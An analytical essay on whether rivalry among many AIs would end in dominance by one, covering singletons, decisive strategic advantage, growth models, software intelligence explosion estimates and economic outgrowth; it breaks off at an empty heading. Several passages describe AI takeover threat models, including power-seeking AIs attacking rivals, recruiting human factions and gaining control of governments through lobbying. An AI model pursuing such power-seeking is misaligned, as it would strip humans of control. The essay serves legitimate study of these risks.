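# Would Rivalry Among Many AIs End in Dominance by One? Increasing Returns and Winner-Take-All Dynamics

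## A world of many AIs, and what it would take for one to dominate

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence call a world multipolar when several AIs, or several groups of people running AIs, hold comparable power and none controls the rest. They usually contrast this with a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the top. A world that starts with many powerful AIs may end with one in charge, and this change is called consolidation.

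In some arguments the rivals are AI systems pursuing their own goals, and in others they are companies or states whose AIs follow instructions. A point that holds for an AI may not hold for a company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an example in *Superintelligence* (2014): a competitor can poach or bribe a company's disgruntled employees, but an AI whose parts all share the same goal has no such employees.

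### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom coined the term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can stop any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and who gets which territory.

"Agency" is meant very broadly here. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability) that nobody else could threaten or thwart, or even a shared moral code. Suppose the code requires followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check on one another, the holdouts do better by joining, which makes the code self-enforcing. *Superintelligence* also counts strong global norms that include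 effective provisions for their own enforcement. A singleton can contain an enormous variety of agents with clashing aims, as a liberal democracy does. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as avoiding an arms race.

The definition is strict enough to exclude a government of the whole Earth if independent space colonies were within reach, because that government would still have rivals it did not control. Two singletons could exist in one universe only if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

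Bostrom's singleton hypothesis holds that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 he judged it "more likely true than not", citing the long historical trend towards larger political units and technologies such as reliable lie detection, though he allowed that cryptography might make central control harder. The hypothesis sets no deadline, and its definition of a singleton is broad enough that a world federation approved by voters in the year 3000 would confirm it. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still expect centuries of rivalry among AIs.

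One asymmetry favours a singleton. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be permanently stable once formed, and *Paths to singleton* (2016), an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's blog, takes as a premise that rivalry can turn into a singleton but never the reverse. If that is right, a multipolar world lasts only if every attempt to form a singleton fails.

Bostrom (2017), in a paper on openness in AI development, describes a multipolar world as one with many AI systems of "comparable levels of capability", built by different people in different countries for different purposes. He doesn't specify how close "comparable" is. The working test for whether the systems are equal enough is whether any of them could take over.

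### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the ability to take over a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to "achieve complete world domination". An actor could have this advantage without using it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a human project that could take over the world but instead helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

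A decisive strategic advantage also depends on how strong the opposition is. Technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it. An AI that could wreck civilisation but would perish in the attempt does not have a decisive strategic advantage, though it is still a catastrophic risk.

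It is much less clear how large a share of the world's resources a would-be dominator needs. Readers argued about this under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book. One of them held that half of world output is far more than necessary, since control of the northern hemisphere's armies might be enough, and that a project could steal wealth instead of producing it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would have a modest fraction of world output. He also thought that somebody was more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with stealing everyone else's. He took more seriously the possibility that AI research could suddenly go from a small part of the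 economy to most of its value, which could raise a company's share of the world's resources from 0.01% to 90%.

Another reader brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that disease and local rebels were responsible for much of their success. Kokotajlo, who joined the thread years later, didn't think this weakened the analogy, because an AI could recruit human factions too. The difference in warning is a harder problem for the analogy. The Aztecs had almost no warning, but Christiano said he would be quite surprised if the world were still completely unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

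### Three routes to consolidation

The most direct route to dominance is to eliminate rivals. *Paths to singleton* gives a simple model of when this is worthwhile. Each agent divides its effort among improving itself, trading and conquest, and it attacks when the resources it expects to capture are worth more than what it gives up by fighting. Among humans, war often isn't worthwhile, because much of a victim's productive capacity dies with them. An AI that captures a data centre can run copies of itself there, which seems to make conquest more attractive. But third parties can band together to punish aggressors, defenders can rig their hardware or code to become useless on capture, and attacking one of a few large powers means losing a major trading partner.

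A leader could instead outgrow everyone else. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a country that grows until it produces more than 99% of global output, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Its rivals would still exist, though they would be tiny by comparison, so the country would have the means to form a singleton but would not yet have formed one. The essay deliberately leaves out military intervention. This is a large omission, because outgrowing the world takes time, and rivals who see it coming have a reason to strike first.

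Rivals could also merge. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai suggests that AIs might combine their utility functions, the numerical scores by which an agent ranks outcomes, and then act as one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all the work humans can do.) *Paths to singleton* describes a grimmer version, in which an AI that holds 30% of what it and its enemy control between them surrenders. The victor then rewrites its own goals to spend some share, between zero and 30%, on what the loser wanted. This is both a merger and a conquest, so the routes to dominance can overlap.

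Merging also blurs the line between the two end states. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on that essay, asked whether a world counts as a singleton if its originally distinct agents cooperate closely enough to act as one. The reply conceded that the boundary is blurry. Under Bostrom's definition, such a world counts if the arrangement can defend itself, so a forecaster who predicts "many AIs, cooperating very well" and one who predicts "a singleton" may have the same future in mind.

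### Size, prizes and head starts

People who discuss runaway leaders often conflate two mechanisms, either of which can occur without the other. Under increasing returns, competitors grow faster as they get larger. In a winner-take-all contest, a competitor with even a small lead wins the whole prize.

Bostrom's 2017 paper has a case that separates winner-take-all dynamics from increasing returns. Several groups race to build the first superintelligent AI, and only one can win. If each group must make every discovery itself, its odds of winning rise more than proportionally with its size. If all of them draw on a shared stock of ideas and the group that adds the last insight wins, the odds rise roughly in proportion to size. A group twice as large then has about twice the chance of winning, but the runner-up still loses. Increasing returns can also exist without a single prize, as when the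 larger of two economies grows faster every year while the smaller keeps growing, trading and paying for an army. Forethought raises the same issue about space. A country with 60% of world output might claim 60% of the solar system's resources, which would lock in the existing balance, or it might claim more than 90%, in which case the scramble for resources would itself make the country dominant.

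A short formula shows when size alone widens a lead. Let x be a rival's size, measured in output or capability, and let it grow at a rate proportional to x raised to the power p:

dx/dt = k·xᵖ

Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·xᵖ⁻¹. When p is above 1, the larger rival has the higher rate and relative gaps widen. When p equals 1, all rivals have the same rate and relative gaps stay the same. When p is below 1, the smaller rival has the higher rate and relative gaps shrink. Suppose the leader starts at 4 and the follower at 1.

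| Exponent p | Follower's size when the leader reaches 100 | Ratio, from 4 to 1 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 25 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 76 to 1 |

In the top row, the absolute gap grows from 3 to 19 while the relative gap nearly closes, so a leader can pull further ahead in tonnes or dollars and still be losing its dominance. The bottom row shows the curve Forethought uses for its illustrations. That curve reaches infinity on a finite date, which no real economy can do, so it can describe growth only for a period before physical limits take effect.

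Nobody knows what p would be. Bostrom's illustrative equations in *Superintelligence* cover two of the cases. If an AI does all the work of improving itself and each step is as hard as the last, p is 1. If the difficulty of each step is inversely proportional to the AI's capability, growth approaches the p = 2 case once the AI contributes far more than its outside help. Forethought expects growth to speed up after AGI because output can then buy more labour, which makes more output. It notes, however, that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. The rule also assumes that each rival grows only from its own resources, and trade and copying both break that assumption.

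Even with p at exactly 1, a lead can be enormous if one side started earlier. When two rivals double at the same steady pace, the ratio of their sizes is

2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

With yearly doubling, a six-month lead gives an advantage of 2 to the power ½, or about 1.4 to 1. With monthly doubling, the advantage is 2 to the power 6, or 64 to 1. This is largely why Kokotajlo thinks gradual progress could still let someone take over the world. He argues that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered all the others. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.

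However, the leader's advantage depends only on the ratio of the follower's lag to the doubling time. If doubling speeds up from yearly to monthly while the lag shrinks from six months to two weeks, the leader is back at 1.4 to 1. Bostrom concedes that faster development does not increase the advantage of a short lead if technology also spreads that much faster.

A head start can also make up for small size. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that even a small nation could do so with a lead of years, or perhaps months, so long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. This is at least arithmetically possible. A country with 1% of world output must double its output between six and seven times to match the other 99%, if everyone else's output stays the same. That would take about seven months if its output doubled every month. If it doubled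 every year, it would take nearly seven years, and the rest of the world is unlikely to stand still for that long.

### Four views of where it leads

Until recently, most discussion assumed that one AI would end up in control, according to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. There are now at least four positions. Bostrom's book is the classic source for the view that a self-improving AI would pull away from its rivals, and Kokotajlo defends a version without a sudden jump. Forethought argues, tentatively, that the largest AI economy could outgrow the rest. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND, models how a temporary first-mover lead might become this kind of economic dominance. Dai expects control to concentrate because AIs can coordinate far more easily than humans can. Millidge, by contrast,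 thinks many AIs will probably persist, because returns to intelligence diminish, hardware is slow to scale and competitors stay close behind. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 17* describe as "perhaps the loudest proponent" of multipolar outcomes, has long held a similar position.

They disagree about the exponent p, how quickly followers can copy a leader, whether AIs can strike bargains that hold, and whether anything, especially space, goes to whoever gets there first. Some of the disagreement may be only about timing. Millidge's many-AI future includes a period of rough equality that is long but not permanent, and such a period could end in Bostrom's singleton. Humans would have to live through the time between the arrival of several AIs more powerful than they are and the end of consolidation, so its length could matter to them as much as its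 outcome.

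## The view that a self-improving AI pulls away from its rivals

In the oldest argument for dominance by one AI, a single project builds an AI that can do AI research. The AI uses that ability to improve itself, a process usually called recursive self-improvement, and soon gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Kokotajlo associates this picture with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and describes it as a single AI "undergoing intelligence explosion all by itself". In the classic version the winner is an AI acting for itself, but a company or a state could win in the same way if its AI stayed obedient.

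A self-improving AI would pull away from its rivals only if AI research sped up a great deal once AIs did it, and if the speed-up helped the leader more than everyone else. Most of the modelling and measurement concerns the speed-up itself. The evidence for it got much stronger in 2026, but there is still little evidence that it favours the leader.

### How the loop works

AI companies already use their systems to write code, analyse papers and generate training data. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what happens once AIs can run the whole cycle, from choosing a research question to building the next AI. A company with such AIs could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, so progress would speed up straight away. Some of the discoveries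 would improve training methods, data or network designs. The company's existing chips would then run better researchers, who would make the next discoveries sooner.

Eth and Davidson focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs speed up progress by improving software alone. This avoids a common objection from sceptics, that AIs couldn't build better chips fast enough to sustain runaway progress, because new software doesn't require new factories. They think the first AIs able to run the whole cycle of software improvement could produce dramatically better AIs within months, on a fixed stock of chips.

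### When the loop speeds up

Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the return to research, r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality here means how much useful work AIs can get out of a given set of chips.

If r is 1, the next doubling of quality takes as much work as all the research done so far, which is twice what the last doubling took. But the AIs doing the work are now twice as productive, so the doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is above 1, the AIs improve faster than the work gets harder, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

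In symbols, let S be software quality and E cumulative research effort. With chips fixed and AIs doing all the research, effort accumulates in proportion to quality:

S = Eʳ and dE/dt = k·S, so dS/dt = r·k·S^(2 − 1/r)

This is the growth rule for rivals of different sizes, with the exponent p equal to 2 − 1/r, so p is above 1 when r is above 1.

| Return to research, r | Exponent p | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before |
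|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 200% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 79% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 71% |

No loop can accelerate forever, so r must eventually fall as software approaches the limits of the chips. AIs do not yet do all the research, so Eth and Davidson estimate r's starting value from the record of human research. They compare the rate at which AI software has improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers. If software quality doubled every year while the workforce took two years to double, r would be about 2. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1 and implies an accelerating loop.

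The estimate uses headcount as a proxy for research effort, and it has less independent support than it might seem. Forethought's later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates the same loop with chips held constant, but it acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. It reaches the fairly moderate conclusion that there would be a significant extra acceleration at about the time AIs overtake top humans in science and engineering, and its results depend a good deal on guesswork. Millidge is more doubtful because he expects returns to intelligence to diminish.

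Automation would also give progress a one-time boost whatever the value of r, because many more researchers would be at work. With r at 0.8, progress could still be very fast for several years, but it would gradually slow.

### Scarce computing power

The most serious objection to the loop is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company could have a million automated researchers but only enough computing power to run a few hundred of their experiments.

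*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an EA Forum post, estimates r from figures for AI labs, using growth rates of 1.1 for software, 0.85 for research labour and 1.3 for computing power. Dividing software growth by labour growth alone, as Eth and Davidson do, gives an r of about 1.3. But the post gives computing power two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third, which lowers r to just under 1. If AIs multiply the labour while the chips stay fixed, only the labour third of the input grows, so the effective return is about a third of r, or 0.3, and the loop slows down sharply.

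Nobody has measured the weights properly, and they make a large difference. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. With the same growth rates, the effective return is a little under 0.6, still below 1. The underlying r would have to exceed 1.8 with these weights for the loop to accelerate on fixed chips. The EA Forum post recommends settling the matter by experiment, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much less the teams with smaller budgets discover.

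Eth and Davidson accept that limited chips and months-long training runs would slow the loop. They reply that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips can do more of both. Computing power is also unlikely to stay fixed, and *How quick and big* treats its further growth as an additional source of progress.

AIs might also waste fewer experiments than people do. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended research tasks. The AI under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every AI, carried them out. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. The human baseline was the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power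 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. If that pace continues, it will loosen the chip constraint considerably. But the acceleration depends on the measure used. When Sherburn scored the same AIs by their final results on the tasks, performance kept doubling every 14.6 months. On either measure, TasteVal is evidence about the speed of progress rather than about any one company's lead. It tested released models, and any company that can use Opus 5.5 for research benefits, including one trying to catch up.

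### Has research already sped up?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the company's own account of how much AI research its agents can do. In October the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on these agents and that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

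These figures show how far OpenAI has got towards having AI do its AI research, but not how much faster that research goes as a result, since a team that automates half its tasks may end up waiting on the other half. They also cover only one company, so they can't show whether OpenAI is gaining on its rivals.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders have to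 take this largely on trust.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on both training computing power and software, so if only software sped up, it must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to around ten times, though Cotra calls it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

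METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks this is too high, because a company whose researchers had become much more productive would also want to buy them more chips for experiments. When Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share falls below half.

Davidson, who co-authored the 2025 estimate of r, takes a position in between. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. Progress at Anthropic doubled although growth in training computing power did not speed up, which counts against the most extreme view of the chip shortage, that extra labour hardly helps. It leaves open a milder view, which he finds more plausible, that chips cap the speed-up at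 several times today's pace. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but says "It could still go either way."

The pace of AI progress can double once without continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves, including one that steepens continuously, to four measures of AI progress. Three measures showed acceleration, and the best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This looks more like one important change of method than compounding self-improvement, although self-improvement that had only just begun to compound would be hard to detect in such data.

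The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, applies a similar explanation to Anthropic. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic adopted the same method a year later. OpenAI's speed-up put it ahead of everyone else, but its lead did not keep growing, and Anthropic caught up and moved into first place after its own speed-up.

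### A sharp drop in pretraining loss

The most striking acceleration of 2026 is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it to solve problems or act as an assistant. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

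This would be a natural result of AIs doing AI research, but it could also have a more ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. On this account, the steep line reflects a backlog being cleared and should flatten out. Results from a few more models would help to tell the two explanations apart.

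Loss also doesn't fully measure what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve scientific problems. Broader indices of capability show no matching break in OpenAI's trend. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how much models gain from producing longer answers.

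The seven-fold figure measures the speed of one company's progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. The gap would widen only if one curve kept falling further below the other.

### Why acceleration alone does not widen a gap

Two hypothetical companies run the same loop, with r at 2, and share nothing. The first doubling takes each of them a year, and one starts six months before the other. When the follower starts, the leader is ahead in software quality by about 1.4 to 1. By the time the leader has doubled its software quality five times, it is ahead by 3.3 to 1, although the follower is still six months behind. To hold the ratio at 1.4 to 1, the follower would have to cut its lag to a little over five weeks by then. This is the strongest form of the self-improvement argument, because the leader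 has no special talent and gains only from starting early.

The argument works only if the leader's discoveries stay private. If they reach the follower through leaks, theft, published papers or departing staff, the follower speeds up too and its lag shrinks. So the leader has to improve itself faster than its rivals can catch up, and a high r doesn't guarantee that.

In 2019, Kokotajlo tried to show that secrecy could be enough for one project to take over the world, even if progress were gradual. He was answering people who said that a project could do this only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, every project draws on a common pool of public ideas and on its own secret discoveries. The project with the most secret ideas has the most to work with, so it innovates faster than any other single project and adds to its secret ideas. Even if the rest of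 the world produces far more ideas in total, no other project keeps up.

He gave several reasons to think a company could keep its secrets for long enough. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which won't speed up 10 to 100 times just because research does. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Investors will support an AI company for years without profits, so it doesn't have to sell its best discoveries. A company also leaks much less than a whole economy, such as Britain's when it tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. Followers could pool their research, but he thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo. Even with gradual progress, he put the chance that one project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

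Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two rivals that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating up a motorway slip road three seconds apart. The distance between the cars, which represents the lead in ideas, grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from the public pool instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. To stay three years ahead when everyone is innovating ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas.

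This removes most of the advantage Kokotajlo had expected from speed. He thought conquest in the industrial era would take a thirty-year lead, so a project three years ahead had a tenth of the lead it needed. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the gap in ideas stays the same, the project is about four months ahead and needs a three-year lead, so it still has about a tenth. One reader suggested that the ability to dominate might depend on the gap in ideas rather than on time. Kokotajlo thought this might be a better model, but he had no data to test it.

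Kokotajlo still accepted part of the argument. He thought leaks would lag behind research, which made a decisive advantage "probably" more likely than in earlier accelerations. He also said he would probably change his mind back if a single company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano's objection that a company could never outfight a major power did not move him much, because he imagined the company, or the AIs that had taken it over, gaining control of a government through lobbying and activism.

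Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the leading companies have secrets worth keeping. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026) relates in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss figures even though he acknowledged that doing so would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Neither case shows how long such secrets last, and the self-improvement argument depends on that.

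### Attack, defence and lag

A leader doesn't have to widen its lead for ever. It only needs to be far enough ahead, for long enough, to disable everyone else. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, who think humans would probably be safer with several AIs than with one, have a simple model of this. The rivals in it are AIs that seek power for themselves, and the first of them attacks as soon as it can. One AI ends up alone if

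attack time < lag + defence time

Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an unprepared rival. Defence time is how long the rival needs to prepare, and the lag is how far behind the leader it is. If the lag is 60 days, attack takes 6 days and defence takes 3, the leader wins almost every time. If the lag is 15 days and attack takes 30, with defence still taking 3, the rival is ready on day 18, before the attack is complete, and the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%. The time each AI takes to become powerful drops out of the inequality because it is the same for both in the model.

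Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards the view that the leading AI would prevail. In cyberwarfare an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so attack tends to be quicker than defence, at least while neither side has invested much. With heavy investment, the defender can find and repair nearly all the flaws, and the advantage may reverse. They also define an attack as permanently disempowering a rival, which is much harder than breaking into its computers, especially if the rival has backups elsewhere or the protection of a nuclear-armed state.

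If faster AI shortened all three times by the same proportion, the result of the inequality would not change. The leader benefits when the attack time falls but the lag does not. In the example, the two companies always stay six months apart, so the leader would eventually gain this advantage if AIs could speed up an attack as much as they speed up research. But an attack that depended on building weapons or moving armies might hardly speed up.

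## The view that the largest AI economy outgrows the rest

Tom Davidson argues in a 2025 essay for Forethought that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He mainly considers rival states, the US and China, whose AIs follow instructions, but he also considers a single company.

### Why a larger economy might grow faster

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. They can use extra output to buy more machines, but not more people to run them. AGI and capable robots would remove that limit.

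Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, explain why this could make growth keep accelerating. Suppose machines do all the work, including research. Doubling the number of machines roughly doubles output. It also doubles research effort, which improves technology, so each machine produces more and total output more than doubles. In their model, output is A·Kᵝ, where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. Growth accelerates if

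β + r > 1

Here r is again the return to research, but for the whole economy's technology instead of AI software. If β is 1, any positive r is enough. Using published estimates of how quickly new ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a β as low as 0.68 would be enough. They give about an even chance that widespread automation followed by growth above 30% a year will happen this century. They also warn that this applies the models well beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

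Davidson illustrates accelerating growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace. Suppose k is 0.1, time is in years, and two countries start at 1.2 and 1.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 8 | 30 | 5 | 6 to 1 |
| 8.3 | 300 | 5.9 | 51 to 1 |

The model breaks down shortly after the last row, when the leader's output becomes infinite. The rows just before that are also hard to trust, and most of the gap opens there. The leader needs two months to double its output at year 8 and six days at year 8.3.

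The argument doesn't require such extreme speeds, because any fixed lag (20 months in the table) produces a larger gap in output as growth speeds up. In Davidson's less extreme example, a country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3% a year. If both economies eventually double every two years and the lag stays at 14 years, the leader is seven doublings ahead. It then has 128 times its rival's output, or more than 99% of their combined output. A lead in output can also bring a lead in weapons. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's output could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance.

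An economy could double every two years, it seems, without breaking physical limits if machines can do all the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US government tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast factories and machines could reproduce themselves. Using present production methods and allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, a fully automated economy running around the clock could double in 9 to 14 months. If people kept consuming a good part of the output, doubling would take one to two years, or slightly longer. But today's economy has too many services and too little heavy industry to grow this fast, and shifting the balance would take several years.

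The same work shows that the largest economy need not win. If two equally large economies could each grow at 80% a year, but one reinvested everything and the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large as the second after two years. A government that could hold down consumption might therefore overtake a bigger rival. Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether authoritarian states could win the industrial race even if they lost the race to AGI.

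### The need for half of world output

Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy than like separate ones, so the largest economy can be a group of countries. The US produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could still trade with each other as a bloc three times its size. With k at 0.1 again and starting sizes of 3 for the bloc and 1 for the US, the bloc would be 21 times as large as the US after three years.

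In an essay for Forethought, Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Such a country also has a strong bargaining position, because it would still outgrow the others if it refused to trade. A country with a smaller share would shrink into irrelevance if it refused, so Davidson doubts that the US could get past half by bargaining with other countries one at a time. The US has not managed to do so in the past hundred years.

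A group of allies could start closer to half of world output than a single country could. Davidson puts the US at about 25% of world output, the EU at 15%, Japan at 4%, the UK at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. That adds up to 50.5%, so the bloc would fall below half if even Australia left. An AI boom inside the bloc would widen its margin.

Even a country with more than half of world output depends on foreign suppliers. If the US lost access to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country with 60% of the total would still have 60%, and if its economy doubled every year, it would return to its earlier output in about 19 months. This argument assumes that every country loses the same proportion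 of its output. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's fell only to a half, the leader's share would drop from 60% to 50% and it would no longer be sure of outgrowing the rest. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, with the leader growing more slowly for a while but never shrinking.

Potential members of a winning bloc might also worry that it will later split. If 51 of 100 equal partners band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody starts. Davidson replies that some will take the risk anyway, and that AI might help members make binding promises not to split. He puts more weight on two other replies. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a national government can stop half of its country's economy from breaking away.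 The second reply applies only to a country that can exceed half the total by itself.

### Britain as a precedent

Davidson thinks the US could plausibly reach about 70% of world output if it leads in AI. He points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. US output is now about a third of the rest of the world's. If it grew eightfold relative to the rest, it would be about 2.7 times as large as the rest, or about 72% of the total. By the same calculation, China's share would rise from 20% to two-thirds.

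However, the eightfold rise took place from 1500 to 1900, and much of it came before the industrial revolution. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, the economic historian Maddison (2003) estimates that Britain's share of world output was 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870, after which it declined. The share roughly tripled from 1700 to 1870, and a similar rise would take the US to about 51%, just over half of world output. The increase from 1820 to 1870 would take it only to about 37%. Maddison cautions that the figures before 1820 involve more conjecture.

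Britain's rise also came partly from its growing share of world population, which went from 0.9% in 1500 to 2.5% in 1870. The comparison may still hold, because AIs and robots would in effect increase the number of workers very quickly.

Britain's rise was steeper in manufacturing. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* reports that its share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold, from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880. That was still less than a quarter of the total, so the first country to industrialise never came near to outgrowing the rest. By 1900 Britain's share had fallen to 18.5%, while the US share had reached 23.6%.

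A group of countries did much better. Europe and the US together went from 23% of world manufacturing in 1750 to 86% in 1900, while China and South Asia fell from 57% to 8%. Historians call this split between rich and poor countries the Great Divergence, and the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI will cause a second one. The first one supports Davidson's bloc more than his single country. It also shows that a bloc can outgrow everyone else without becoming one power, since the industrial countries remained rivals and fought two world wars within the next fifty years.

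### Keeping the advantage

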